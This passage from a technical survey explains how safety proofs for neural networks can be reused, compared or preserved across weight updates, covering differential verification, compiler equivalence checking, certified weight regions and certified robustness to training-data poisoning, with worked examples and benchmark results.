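The overhead is the time spent making and checking the templates, as a fraction of the verification time without them. Suppose the network has seven layers and the overhead is 10%. If 80% of tasks match after layer 2, verification is about 1.9 times faster. Even if every task matches after layer 6, the speedup is less than 1.05, because only one layer remains to skip. If fewer than 14% of tasks match after layer 2, the templates make verification slower.

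The match rate depends partly on stable units, which stay on or stay off for all the inputs in a task. The verifier has to approximate unstable units. A template that covers several tasks has to allow for every unit that is unstable in any of them. If the tasks have different unstable units, the template contains so many approximations that the verifier probably can't prove it safe.

Das and colleagues measured how many units were stable across most tasks for the same image. The share was usually low in the first layer and higher in later layers, and match rates followed the same pattern. Networks with certified training mostly had more matches than ordinarily trained ones. But stable units didn't guarantee a match. In the early layers of two CIFAR-10 networks, many units were stable across tasks, but their ranges of values differed too much for a template to cover them.

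Das and colleagues built a tool, FastCert, that tests templates on 200 sample tasks per image. It then chooses the layers and the number of templates, or uses none if they wouldn't save time. In their experiments, they checked robustness to changes in any three pixels, with 750,000 tasks per network. On average, FastCert was 1.13 times as fast as the earlier method, which always puts one template at each of layers 2 and 3. The best speedup over using no templates was 2.1 times. On networks where templates didn't help, the earlier method slowed verification by about 10% on average and FastCert by 1.6%.

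All of these tasks reused proofs within one network, so the 1.13 doesn't measure how much work reuse would save after an update. The formula for the work required still applies after an update, with the work of proving the templates again added to the overhead. One template can replace hundreds of separate checks, so proving it again may be worthwhile. But if the update makes different units unstable, the old templates will match fewer tasks or fail their new proofs.

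### Facts that depend on the weights

A verifier also finds combinations of on and off neurons that no input that breaks the property can produce. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, store these combinations, called conflicts, so that the verifier can skip them in later tasks. This is sound if the later task uses the same network and has a smaller set of possible violations, for example because its input region is smaller.

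In one test, the networks were safety certificates for a spacecraft docking system. When a proof took too long, the verifier divided the input region and kept the conflicts it had already found. Reusing these conflicts reduced the average time from 84 to 44 seconds, a speedup of 1.9. In another test, the verifier searched for the largest radius within which an MNIST classifier's output stayed the same, and reusing conflicts made the search 1.35 times as fast.

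After an update, conflicts are riskier to reuse than splits, because splits cover all inputs whatever the weights are. In the original small network, a and b are never both on, so the verifier can record this as a conflict. After the fine-tuning step, both are on at (0.8, 0.85). A verifier that reused the old conflict would skip the inputs where both are on. The output there happens to be at most 0.1, but that doesn't follow from the old conflict.

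The spacecraft experiment involved such weight changes because its training procedure alternated between verifying a certificate and retraining it on the counterexamples. Elsaleh and colleagues reused conflicts only while dividing up a single task, so they did not carry any over from one set of weights to the next. A verifier would have to prove a conflict again for the new weights before reusing it. POSTECH's *Utilization of Activation Property for Efficient Incremental Neural Network Verification* describes a project to store such combinations and apply them to similar networks. In October 2025, the researchers were still looking for an efficient way to reduce each combination to the few units that matter.

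## Can the old and new networks be compared directly?

Reusing a proof tree still requires proving the property again for the new weights. With differential verification, a developer can instead bound how much the update changes the network's output and combine that bound with the old proof's result. This is the closest counterpart to translation validation, with the old network in place of the source program and the new network in place of the compiled one.

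Bounding the two networks separately gives too wide a range for the difference between their outputs. For the small network, plain intervals put the old output y between 0 and 2, and the new output y′ between 0 and 2.1. From these ranges alone, the change y′ − y could be anything from −2 to 2.1, although it is actually between 0 and 0.1. The range is too wide because the calculation combines one network's largest output with the other's smallest, even though those outputs come from different inputs.

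### Following the difference through the layers

Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, go through both networks together and bound the difference at every unit. Suppose a unit multiplies an input h by a weight w in the old network, and h′ by w′ in the new one. Adding and subtracting w′h gives

w′h′ − wh = w′(h′ − h) + (w′ − w)h

The first term is the difference in the input, carried over from earlier layers, multiplied by the new weight. The second is the change in this weight multiplied by the old input. Adding these terms for all the unit's inputs gives d, the change in the unit's sum.

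ReLU never increases a difference or reverses its direction. If a unit's sum changes by d, its output rises by between 0 and d when d is positive, and falls by at most |d| when d is negative. So if d lies between l and u, the change in the output lies between min(l, 0) and max(u, 0). The verifier can often narrow this range. If the unit is always on in both networks, the output changes by exactly d, and if it is always off in both, the output doesn't change. If the unit's old output was at most 0.02, the output can't fall by more than 0.02, however far the sum falls.

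In the small network, the inputs are the same before and after the update, so the only difference in the first layer comes from the changed weight and equals (1.1 − 1)x₁, which lies between 0 and 0.1. ReLU keeps the difference in that range. Unit b and the last layer's weights haven't changed, so y′ − y also lies between 0 and 0.1. The old proof gave y ≤ 1, so y′ ≤ 1.1, which is the new network's true maximum.

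If the update had also raised the weight of a in the last layer from 1 to 1.2, both terms would contribute to the bound. The existing difference would grow to at most 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.12, and the weight change would add at most 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, for a total of 0.32. This growth can be large over many layers. In the chain of ten units from the first section, each layer multiplies the difference so far by 1.1 and adds 0.1, so the bound reaches 1.59.

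Paulsen and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a network of two hidden layers whose weights they rounded to whole numbers. Bounding the original and rounded networks separately put the change in output between −25.76 and 22.93. Tracking the difference between them narrowed that range to between −0.53 and 6.81. The researchers also compared a network with an exact copy. ReluDiff proved in under a second that the outputs were the same, because every difference it tracked was 0. The existing verifier ReluVal ran for several hours without proving this, and DeepPoly, another verifier, could never have proved it.

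When the bounds are too loose, ReluDiff splits the range of one input. It chooses an input for which the two networks' gradients differ most, since an input can strongly affect both outputs but barely affect the difference between them. In tests on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, digit recognition and activity recognition, it proved 745 of 842 properties, and no other tool proved more than 413. *NeuroDiff* (2020), by the same researchers, tightened the approximations.

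### What counts as equivalent?

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, compare several definitions of equivalence. Two networks f and f′ are ε-equivalent on a set of inputs X if their outputs are always close:

for every x in X, |f(x) − f′(x)| < ε

When the networks have several outputs, the bound applies to a measure of their overall difference, such as the largest difference in any single output. For classifiers, Top-1 equivalence requires only that both networks give the highest score to the same label for every x in X.

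Neither definition implies the other. If the scores of two labels change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, each score moves by only 0.02 but the predicted label changes. If an update doubles every score, the scores may move a long way while every predicted label stays the same.

Top-1 equivalence almost never holds over a large region. A classifier divides its input space into areas with different labels, and an update usually shifts the borders at least slightly. The two networks then give different labels to any input between the old border and the new one. Verifiers have therefore mostly proved Top-1 equivalence in small neighbourhoods of chosen images, which may contain no border.

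Difference bounds also do not help prove top-1 equivalence. Suppose a verifier has shown that an update can reduce the gap between two scores by at most 0.3. Top-1 equivalence has to hold even where the old gap was 0, and there the new gap could be −0.3, which would change the label. The bound guarantees the same label only where the old gap was larger than 0.3.

Teuber and colleagues therefore require the same label only on inputs for which the old network's confidence is at least δ. Classifiers compute confidence by applying softmax to their scores, so a confidence of at least δ means that the top score exceeds every other score by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). For δ = 90%, this is ln 9, or about 2.2. If no score differs by more than 1 between the two networks, the gap between the top score and any other shrinks by at most 2, so every label the old network gave with at least 90% confidence stays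 the same.

### How much can these tools prove?

Teuber and colleagues built VeryDiff, which represents the difference between the networks as a zonotope. In the small network, x₁ is 0.5 + 0.5ε₁, so the change in the sum of unit a is 0.05 + 0.05ε₁. This expression shares ε₁ with the two networks' zonotopes, so the verifier tracks which differences occur with which inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* gives an example in which this method bounds the difference between two copies of a network by exactly 0.

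The table shows how many tasks VeryDiff proved with and without following the difference, and how many α,β-CROWN proved. The last column gives the counterexamples VeryDiff found. The first three rows concern ε-equivalence, and the last row concerns labels given with high confidence by networks that sort particle collisions for CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

| Networks | Change | Tasks | Proved with differences | Proved without | α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples |
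|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5–30% of units removed | 306 | 150 | 149 | 121 | 153 |
| MNIST | 5% of units removed | 701 | 352 | 23 | 175 | 62 |
| MNIST | 21% or 51% of weights removed, then retrained | 3,200 | 484 | 106 | – | 310 |
| Particle collisions | 10–50% of units removed, then retrained | 1,600 | 77 | 73 | 18 | 1,427 |

Tracking the difference between the two networks hardly mattered on ACAS Xu, whose networks have only five inputs, so splitting the input ranges was enough. It mattered much more on the MNIST networks, which have 784 inputs, too many to split finely. Among tasks that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically 15 times as fast as α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu and over 300 times as fast on the particle networks. It was typically 43 times as fast as *NeuroDiff* on ACAS Xu and 4.5 times as fast on MNIST. α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples for the MNIST networks, 110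 to VeryDiff's 62.

The third row comes closest to fine-tuning, because gradient descent changed the weights after the pruning. VeryDiff proved more than four times as many tasks when it followed the difference, but three quarters of the tasks remained undecided after two minutes each. In further tests on networks that classify rice grains, the advantage shrank as the total change in the weights grew, and it was smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two.

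Equivalence was often false for the particle networks. Teuber and colleagues tried large input regions and confidence thresholds from 50% to 99.99999%, and 89% of the tasks had a counterexample. Some of these failures were unsurprising because several of the pruned networks had fallen from about 75% accuracy to below 50%. But for one network with 10% of its units removed, VeryDiff proved in five minutes that every label given with at least 90% confidence stayed the same. Without tracking the difference between the two networks, it had covered only 19% of the input region after ten minutes.

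In the worst case, comparing two networks is no easier than verifying one. Finding a violation of ε-equivalence was already known to be NP-complete, and Teuber and colleagues proved the same for Top-1 equivalence. The speedups depend on the two networks having similar weights.

### Splitting on the difference

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) proposes splitting on the sign of a difference instead of on whether a unit is on or off. Its method, SABRE, compares one network on two slightly different inputs to prove global robustness. The calculation is much like that for comparing two networks on one input.

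Suppose a unit's sum can change by any amount d from −1 to 1. Straight-line bounds on the change in the unit's output then allow any value from −0.5 to 0.5 at d = 0, where the true change is 0. If the verifier treats d ≥ 0 and d ≤ 0 as separate cases, the output change lies between 0 and d when d ≥ 0, and between d and 0 when d ≤ 0. Both cases give exactly 0 at d = 0.

Fukuda and colleagues tried 817 problems, of which an earlier tool solved 115 without splitting. Of the rest, splitting on differences solved 204, while two methods that split on individual units solved 93 and 98. On the CIFAR-10 network, however, splitting on differences solved fewer of the remaining problems (23) than the other two methods (28 and 31). Splitting on differences is also incomplete, because the sign of a difference doesn't determine whether either unit is on. The tests don't show how well it would work for two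 sets of weights.

### Similar on most inputs

A single input on which the outputs differ by more than ε refutes ε-equivalence, however rare such inputs are. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) argues that this is too strict for compression, because a compressed network that differs on 0.5% of inputs fails just like one that differs on 10%. It instead requires the outputs to be within ε of each other on at least a share γ of the input region. In the small network, the update changes the output by more than 0.05 on about 39% of the input square, so the two versions meet this requirement for ε = 0.05 and γ of about 61%. They also meet it for ε = 0.1 and γ = 100%.

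SimCert finds two linear functions of the input that enclose the difference between the networks, and bounds the probability that these functions stay within ε for a random input. It uses Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance of a random quantity as well as its range, whereas earlier methods used Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range. This helps when most differences are much smaller than the largest possible one, as Li and colleagues expect after compression.

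In the paper's example, x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the difference is at most 0.5 in size with probability at least 13.9%, and Bernstein's raises this bound to 23.6%. Both are far below the true probability, which is at least about 78% because the upper function never exceeds 0.43 and the lower one stays above −0.5 whenever x is greater than about −0.56. This direct calculation is much harder with hundreds of inputs, which is why the inequalities are useful.

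SimCert also handles pruned networks. It replaces each unit missing from the pruned network with one that always outputs 0, so that the layers of both networks match unit for unit.

The share γ measures volume in a region around a chosen input, and real inputs may be distributed quite differently. The certificate also doesn't limit how much the two networks differ on the remaining inputs. If γ is 99%, the other 1% could include every situation in which the network has to brake, and an attacker could search for inputs in that 1%.

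### Same weights, rewritten computation

Requiring equivalence makes more sense when the weights stay fixed, as when a machine-learning compiler rearranges a model's arithmetic or engineers split a large model across many chips. The original model is then a complete specification of what the new version should compute.

Even so, the outputs are rarely identical, because compilers often reorder floating-point sums, which changes the rounding. A correct translation can therefore shift the scores slightly and even change the label of an input near a decision boundary. Someone checking the translation has to distinguish these harmless differences from bugs.

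One solution is to ignore rounding and prove that the two computations agree in exact arithmetic. Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025) do this in *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* with a tool called Scalify. Scalify represents each version of a model as a graph of operations, such as multiplying, adding and rearranging arrays. Suppose the single-chip version computes x₁w₁ + x₂w₂, while the distributed version computes x₁w₁ on one chip and x₂w₂ on another, then adds the results. Scalify has a rewrite rule under which these two procedures are equal.

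Scalify applies many such rules, keeps every form it derives, and groups the expressions it has shown to be equal. If the final outputs of both graphs are in the same group, the two versions are equivalent. To keep the groups manageable, Scalify works one layer at a time and reuses its results for layers with the same structure. This let it verify Llama-3.1-405B, a language model with 405 billion weights, within minutes on an ordinary machine. Zulkifli and colleagues report that an earlier approach, which translates the graphs into formulas for a solver, can take days on very large models.

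Scalify found five previously unknown bugs in two of Amazon's frameworks for running large models, and detected 17 of 19 known bugs that the researchers had reproduced. A typical error gives an array the right shape but puts its numbers in the wrong order, so the program keeps running but produces bad results. Scalify can also identify the operation where the two graphs diverge. However, it may fail to verify a correct graph if it lacks a suitable rule. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026), which compares versions of a model written in different frameworks, tries to discover missing rules during verification.

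The rules hold for any numbers in the arrays, so a proof of this kind remains valid after fine-tuning as long as the graphs stay the same. It shows that the distributed model computes the same function as the original for every θ, but not that this function is safe.

Graph proofs also do not cover the hardware. In *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators*, Gaonkar, He and colleagues (2026) use a formal description of a specialised chip to prove that its commands are equivalent to the part of a program they replace. Their hardest case, one layer of a network, involved 29 loops, and a user had to help match the loops and memory layouts. For a small circuit, a solver can sometimes compare every bit. *EquivFusion* (2026) proved an 8-bit circuit equivalent to the program that specified it, and found a mismatch when both had 32-bit outputs.

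For whole production compilers, engineers still rely mostly on testing. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat et al., 2026) describes how Google tests the compiler for its own AI chips. Nearly 200,000 standard test cases miss some errors, so the engineers also compare outputs, within set tolerances, on automatically generated programs and on operations taken from real workloads. AI agents write tests, track down failures and draft fixes, which people review. This work has fixed more than 142 bugs, and another 103 findings are under review. It has found far more bugs than Scalify, though in a different compiler and with much greater resources, but it can't prove that none remain.

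A statistical test can compare the programs as they run, including rounding. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often compilation changes a model's label for random inputs near a chosen one. Small samples can miss rare changes, so it takes about 3,000 inputs without a label change to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%.

ProCerDCL samples until it accepts or rejects the limit or reaches a maximum number of samples. With a limit of 0.1%, it accepted 817 of 840 combinations of input and compiler, rejected 4 and left 19 undecided. Acceptance applies only to the chosen distribution of inputs, and harmless rounding near a border may cause a rejection.

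Difference bounds become useful again when engineers deliberately replace part of the computation with an approximation. One kind of encryption lets a server run a network on data it can't read, but supports only operations such as addition and multiplication, so engineers replace each ReLU with a polynomial that is accurate within a limited range. Outside that range the polynomial grows rapidly, and the output can become meaningless. In *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) slightly altered normal inputs to one CIFAR-10 network and could corrupt the output for about 47% of them. They then used differential verification to bound the values at every unit, choose polynomials that are accurate for all those values, and bound the error in the final output.

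### When behaviour should change

Being close to the old network is useful only if the old network was safe. Suppose the coefficient of x₁ in unit a had been 1.6 before the update, so that the network returned 1.6 on the input (1, 0) and broke its limit of 1.5. A new network within 0.05 of it on every input must return at least 1.55 on (1, 0), so the equivalence proof shows that the fault is still present. Any repair has to change that output by at least 0.1, which is more than the 0.05 allowed.

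Restricting the comparison to confident predictions doesn't avoid this problem. Teuber and colleagues trust the old network's confidence. If the old network was confidently wrong about an input, the proof shows that the new network gives the same wrong label.

Learning creates a similar conflict even when the old network was safe. If training on the example from the first section continued until the network returned 1.5 on the input (1, 0), its output there would rise by 0.5. A developer who insisted on ε = 0.1 would reject the network because it had learned the example. With ε = 0.5, the old result y ≤ 1 would be just enough to prove y′ ≤ 1.5.

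The developer could instead require the two networks' outputs to be close only where behaviour should stay the same. Suppose the developer declares that the update should change behaviour only where x₁ > 0.5. Outside that scope, the single fine-tuning step changes the output by at most 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which the same difference calculation proves. Inside it, the developer would still need a separate proof that y′ ≤ 1.5. This works because a simple inequality describes the scope. A scope such as "medical questions" can't be described in a comparable way using a language model's input numbers, so a verifier has no region over which to bound the difference.

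## Can a range of weights be certified before training?

A developer can also write the proof before the update exists. The developer certifies a safe weight region, which is a set of weight lists that all have the property, and then accepts any update that ends inside it.

In the small network, let w be the coefficient of x₁ in unit a, and suppose no other weight may change. As noted earlier, y stays within its limit of 1.5 when w is between 1 and 1.5. Lower values are safe too, because they can only reduce the output. If further training would set w to 1.6, the developer moves it back to 1.5, the nearest safe value. Researchers call this projection.

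To set a region for all four weights, the developer has to choose which weights can rise further. The inputs are never negative, so raising a weight can only raise the output, and it is enough to check the network with every weight at its highest value. One safe region lets the coefficients 1 rise to 1.5 and the coefficients −1 rise to −0.75. When both units are on, the output is then at most 0.75x₁ + 0.75x₂, which is at most 1.5. Another safe region lets the coefficient of x₂ in unit a rise to −0.5, but keeps the coefficient of x₁ in unit b at −1 or below. Letting the first rise to −0.5 and the second to −0.75 would be unsafe, because the output could reach 1.75 at (1, 1).

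Plain intervals computed over the whole input square at once can't certify any of these regions, because they give only y ≤ 2 even for the original weights alone, as an earlier section showed. They do work when the input is fixed. At (1, 0), if w lies between 0.5 and 1.5, then so does a, and b is 0, which proves y ≤ 1.5 at that input for all these weights.

### Finding a large region

In December 2025, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues published a general method that certifies many weights at individual inputs. It uses a score φ for how badly a network does on an input x with correct label c. In their experiments, the average score is the error rate. A locally invariant domain, their name for a safe weight region, is a connected set T of weight lists that contains the current weights and satisfies:

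for every θ′ in T, the average of φ(θ′, x, c) over the task's data distribution is at most δ.

With δ = 0.1, every network in T is at least 90% accurate on the task. This guarantee is weaker than a property such as y ≤ 1.5, which must hold for every input. An update that stays inside T could move the errors from harmless inputs to dangerous ones.

The set that contains only the current weights satisfies the definition but allows no updates, so the aim is to find the largest set that does. Because searching all possible shapes is infeasible, the experiments use boxes, which give each weight its own lower and upper limit.

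To test a box, the method takes a sample of labelled inputs and runs each one through the network using interval arithmetic, which treats both the weights and the values they multiply as ranges. If a weight is m ± r and the incoming value is n ± s, their product lies within |m|s + r|n| + rs of mn. For example, 1 ± 0.1 times 2 ± 0.2 gives 2 ± 0.42, or 1.58 to 2.42, which is slightly wider than the true range of 1.62 to 2.42. If the lowest possible score for the correct label at the last layer is higher than the highest possible score for every other label, every network in the box classifies the input correctly. The share of sampled inputs that pass this test is the box's certified accuracy on that sample. Computing it takes at most about four times as long as running the network normally.

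This figure can be too low even when the ranges for each input are exact. Suppose the weights at one end of a box misclassify one image and the weights at the other end misclassify another, but no weights in the box misclassify both. Every network in the box then has an accuracy of at least 50% on the two images. The method gives an accuracy of 0 because it checks each image separately and finds a possible failure for both.

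The search for a large box maximises

size of the box + λ × (δ − bound on the error rate)

where λ, which is never negative, sets the penalty for exceeding the permitted error. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the box's limits by gradient steps and adjusting λ, which rises while the box breaks the error limit. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the search uses the probability that the network gives the correct label instead. It may also stop at a box that slightly breaks the limit. The researchers therefore compute the final certificate separately, using real accuracy.

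The largest boxes were not the most useful, because the search tended to widen the limits on weights that hardly affected the output while leaving almost no room for the weights that the next task needed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore stop the search early and save several boxes along the way. During later training, they can project the weights onto the nearest box or onto the one that gives the best result on the new data.

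InterContiNet, a 2022 method by Wolczyk and colleagues, already used intervals of weights to prevent a network from forgetting earlier tasks. As Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe it, InterContiNet starts with a large box of weights that may be unsafe and shrinks it by gradient descent until it meets an accuracy threshold, without trying to find the largest valid box. They also found the method numerically unstable. One of its learning rates ranged from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰ in the original experiments, and in their tests the boxes often collapsed until the weights could hardly change.

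### Staying inside

Projection onto a box lowers any weight above its upper limit to that limit and raises any weight below its lower limit to that limit. Doing this after every gradient step lets the remaining weights adjust to the restriction. An outsider who has the new weights can check an update by comparing each weight with its two limits. If the developer keeps the weights secret, a cryptographic proof could replace this comparison.

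Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that the publisher of a model could supply such limits to people who want to fine-tune it. But anyone who has the weights can train without the limits, so the limits work only if people apply them or if someone checks the result.

When a network learns several tasks in turn, each task gets its own box, and later training must stay where the boxes overlap. Suppose a second task requires the small network to return at least 1.2 on the input (1, 0). Then w must lie between 1.2 and 1.5. If a third task requires an output of at most 1.1 on that input, no permitted weight meets the requirement. The developer can sometimes find more permitted weights by keeping some data from the old tasks and computing a new box around the current weights.

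### Every weight, but only sampled inputs

A certificate of this kind covers infinitely many networks but only the inputs in the sample. To extend it to the whole data distribution, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. With N independent samples and a permitted failure probability β, it subtracts

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

from the certified accuracy. For 10,000 samples and 99% confidence, this is √(4.605/20,000) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. If the interval calculation succeeds on 92% of the samples, every network in the box is at least 90.5% accurate on new inputs from the same distribution. With 1,000 samples the correction is 4.8 points. With 200, the number that one version of the method draws from each old task, it is 10.7 points.

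The correction doesn't grow with the number of weights, because we use the sample to estimate only one quantity, the share of all inputs on which the calculation would succeed for the whole box. This share doesn't depend on which weights in the box training later selects, so one correction covers them all.

However, Hoeffding's inequality applies in this form only if the box is chosen without using the sample. Keeping the sample out of the network's training isn't enough if the search for the box still uses it. The search might then give a weight a wide range because changing it causes no errors on these particular images, although it would cause many on others. The measured accuracy would likely be too high. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for data held out during training, but their published algorithm uses the same dataset to train the network and compute the box.

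The remedy is to search with one dataset and certify the finished box with another that neither the training nor the search has used. A developer can certify several boxes on that second dataset with a slightly larger correction. For example, the Split-MNIST search described below saved ten boxes, one every 20 steps. To certify all ten together, the developer would divide β by ten, which raises the correction for 10,000 samples from 1.5 to 1.9 points.

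### How much can the network still learn?

Split-MNIST divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, which a small network learns one after another. In the easiest version, the network is given the pair each image belongs to, and every method designed to prevent forgetting does well. In the hardest version, it has to distinguish all the digits it has been trained on so far. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that their average accuracy on the hardest version is competitive with that of methods that offer no guarantee.

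Their further tests on this hard version show how restrictive a box can be. A network trained inside an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on the second pair of digits. When the researchers used a little data from the second task to estimate which weights it would need, and fixed the other 82.5%, accuracy rose to 73%. Without that data, their best result was about 39%, from fixing the 5% of weights that mattered most for the first task. The results varied widely between runs. The guarantee for the first task doesn't depend on the new data, but the network may learn little unless the developer has some idea of what that data will be.

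Learning two tasks took 43 seconds on average, including 13 to find the box. Ordinary training took 16 seconds, and InterContiNet took 70.

For Split-CIFAR10, the researchers trained a larger image network, ResNet18, on the first task and then changed only a small classifier on top of it. When each task was to tell animals from vehicles, with new kinds of each, their method was consistently more accurate than the alternatives. Its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the alternatives' measured accuracy, as expected from a worst-case bound.

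In their tests with language models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues kept the models' own weights fixed. They used five existing models to turn texts into embeddings, trained one linear layer to recognise hate speech from them, and certified a box for that layer alone. They then adapted the layer to five other hate-speech datasets. Accuracy on the new data was sometimes slightly lower than with a method without guarantees, but the certified accuracy on the original data remained useful. A similar test adapted a classifier of English reviews to other languages. These cases are much easier than fine-tuning a language model, because with fixed embeddings and one linear layer, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of every score.

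### Covering more than a sample

No statistical correction is needed when there are few enough inputs to list. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the method to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error which action to take in each state. It tests the method on small grid worlds such as Frozen Lake, where the network has to reach a goal without stepping into a hole. The developer labels every action that could lead straight into a hole as unsafe. For every choice of weights in the box, the network's preferred action must then be safe in every state where an unsafe action exists.

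Suppose two of the four actions in a state are safe, and the network gives them a combined probability above 2/3. The likelier safe action then has a probability above 1/3, and each unsafe action has less than 1/3, so the most probable action must be safe. The certificate relies on this fact and uses interval arithmetic to prove a lower bound on the combined probability for all weights in the box.

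The table shows averages over ten runs on a 4 × 4 grid, after the network learned a second map with holes in different places. Elastic weight consolidation is a common method that penalises changes to important weights but gives no guarantee.

| Training on the second map | Dangerous states of the old map with a safe choice | Old map completed without falling in | Goal reached on old map | Goal reached on new map |
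|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The third column counts every run that avoided the holes, including those that never reached the goal. On an 8 × 8 grid, SafeAdapt did slightly worse on the new map than the other two methods but stayed safe on the old one. Its guarantee covers only the old map, so it doesn't rule out stepping into a hole on the new one. The guarantee also requires the network to always take its most probable action.

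For continuous inputs, a certificate can cover a whole region of inputs if the method rechecks it during training. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (Pham and Sun, 2024) does this for classifiers. ("Regression" here means losing behaviour that used to be correct.) The certificate gives a lower and upper limit for every unit, and anyone can check it one layer at a time by confirming that each layer's limits imply the next layer's.

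After each round of retraining, their program checks whether the limits still hold. If they don't, it tries to verify the property again, and if that fails, it adjusts the constants in the units that broke their limits. For example, one template in the section on proof reuse required a to be at most 1.2 when x₁ is between 0.8 and 1 and x₂ is at most 0.1. If training raises w to 1.3, a can reach 1.3. Subtracting 0.1 inside the unit brings the maximum back to 1.2. When no adjustment works, the program can relax limits that are stricter than the property requires, and if this fails too, it abandons the certificate.

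In the trials, ordinary retraining broke a safety property in 5 of 42 ACAS Xu networks and all 50 robustness properties of an MNIST and a CIFAR-10 classifier. The full method preserved every property. Adding a few training examples from the certified input regions, labelled by the old network, produced most of the benefit and is much simpler than the repairs. Only one network needed its constants adjusted. Pham and Sun can't guarantee in advance that a property will survive retraining, but any certificate that remains is valid for every input in its region.

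### Why early layers freeze

A box for a deep network has to be much narrower than one for a shallow network, partly because the effects of weight changes multiply from layer to layer. In the chain of ten units from the first section, keeping the output below 1.5 for an input of 1 means limiting each coefficient to about 1.041. With a single unit, the limit would be 1.5.

Interval arithmetic makes this worse because it tracks each unit's range separately and so misses cancellations. Each layer multiplies the uncertainty by the sum of the absolute values of a unit's incoming weights. If every unit has 100 incoming weights of size 0.1, an uncertainty of ±0.001 can become ±0.01 after one layer and ±1 after three. Uncertainty in the first layer's weights passes through every later layer, so the search allows the widest ranges in the last layers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early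 layers of a deep network may be effectively frozen. Training such a network would be much like training a new classifier on fixed embeddings.

Research on hardware faults offers tighter bounds. Memory errors and imprecise analogue chips can alter a network's weights. *ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) calculates whether a network still classifies an image correctly when every weight in a layer may change a little. It represents the possible values of the units as a set that records how each weight change affects each unit, so many effects that cancel in the network also cancel in the calculation. For a single image, the set is exact for the first altered layer before its ReLUs are applied. The ReLUs that follow require approximations, and so does any second altered layer, because its uncertain weights multiply uncertain inputs.

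On an MNIST network with six layers, ModelStar proved that 189 of 200 images keep their correct label when every weight in the first layer changes by up to 0.03% of the range of that layer's weights. A method from 2020 proved this for 52. For some changes to the third and fourth layers together, ModelStar succeeded on all 200 images and the 2020 method on none. The fourth and fifth layers have the same number of weights, but the fourth tolerated smaller changes because its outputs pass through more ReLUs.

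These changes are less than a sixth as large as those from rounding weights to 256 evenly spaced values, which moves them by up to 0.2% of their range. ModelStar is also slow on large networks. When Zubair and colleagues allowed changes of 1% in one layer of the image classifier VGG19, each image took two hours on average. Each result also covers only a single input. The safety properties of ACAS Xu cover regions of inputs, but Zubair and colleagues tested only the midpoint of each region.

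There are also theoretical reasons to expect certification to be hard. Ordinary verifiers can settle each on–off pattern with linear methods because the weights are fixed. When the weights are unknown too, the network's output involves products of unknowns. For example, a chain of two units with weights v and w stays below 1.5 on the input 1 only if vw is below 1.5, and no linear condition expresses this exactly. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that deciding whether every network in a box is safe is complete for ∀ℝ, the class of questions about whether polynomial conditions hold for all real numbers. Researchers believe that problems complete for this class are harder than verifying one ReLU network.

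The problem remains difficult even when the box is very narrow. However, the proof uses networks where the same weight appears in two places, as in image classifiers with convolutional layers. Wurm leaves open whether the result also holds when each weight appears only once. The result concerns exact answers in the worst case, so methods like interval arithmetic can still certify some boxes quickly. But it means developers of complete verifiers can't simply add the weights as extra unknowns to their existing linear encodings.

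### Bounding the training itself

A developer can also calculate which weights a given training run could produce, instead of choosing a region and forcing training to stay in it. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) do this in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* for an attacker who can tamper with the training data to a limited extent. For each weight, they compute an interval that contains every value training could reach under such an attack. Any property they prove for all weights in these intervals therefore holds for every such attack.

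Suppose an attacker can change the desired output in the small network's training example from 1.5 to anything between 1.4 and 1.6. The gradient for w then lies between −1.2 and −0.8, so one step with a learning rate of 0.1 takes w from 1 to somewhere between 1.08 and 1.12. Every value of w up to 1.5 is safe, so the attack can't make the network break its limit, and no projection is necessary.

The bounds loosen at the second step. The gradient is now 2(w − t), where t is the desired output, and it lies between −1.04 and −0.56. Bounding w and its gradient separately puts the new w between 1.136 and 1.224. The true range is narrower, 1.144 to 1.216, because a larger w also gets a smaller push upwards, which the separate bounds ignore. Such errors can build up over a long training run, on top of those that build up from layer to layer.

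For this kind of certificate, the developer has to know the training procedure, the starting weights and most of the data, which is much more than a safe weight region requires. TheOK result applies only to that training run. However, the certificate limits what an attacker can achieve without restricting what the network learns from honest data. In a 2025 paper on abstract gradient training, Sosnin, Wicker, Collyer and Tsay extend the approach to unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training examples, and to differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the result.

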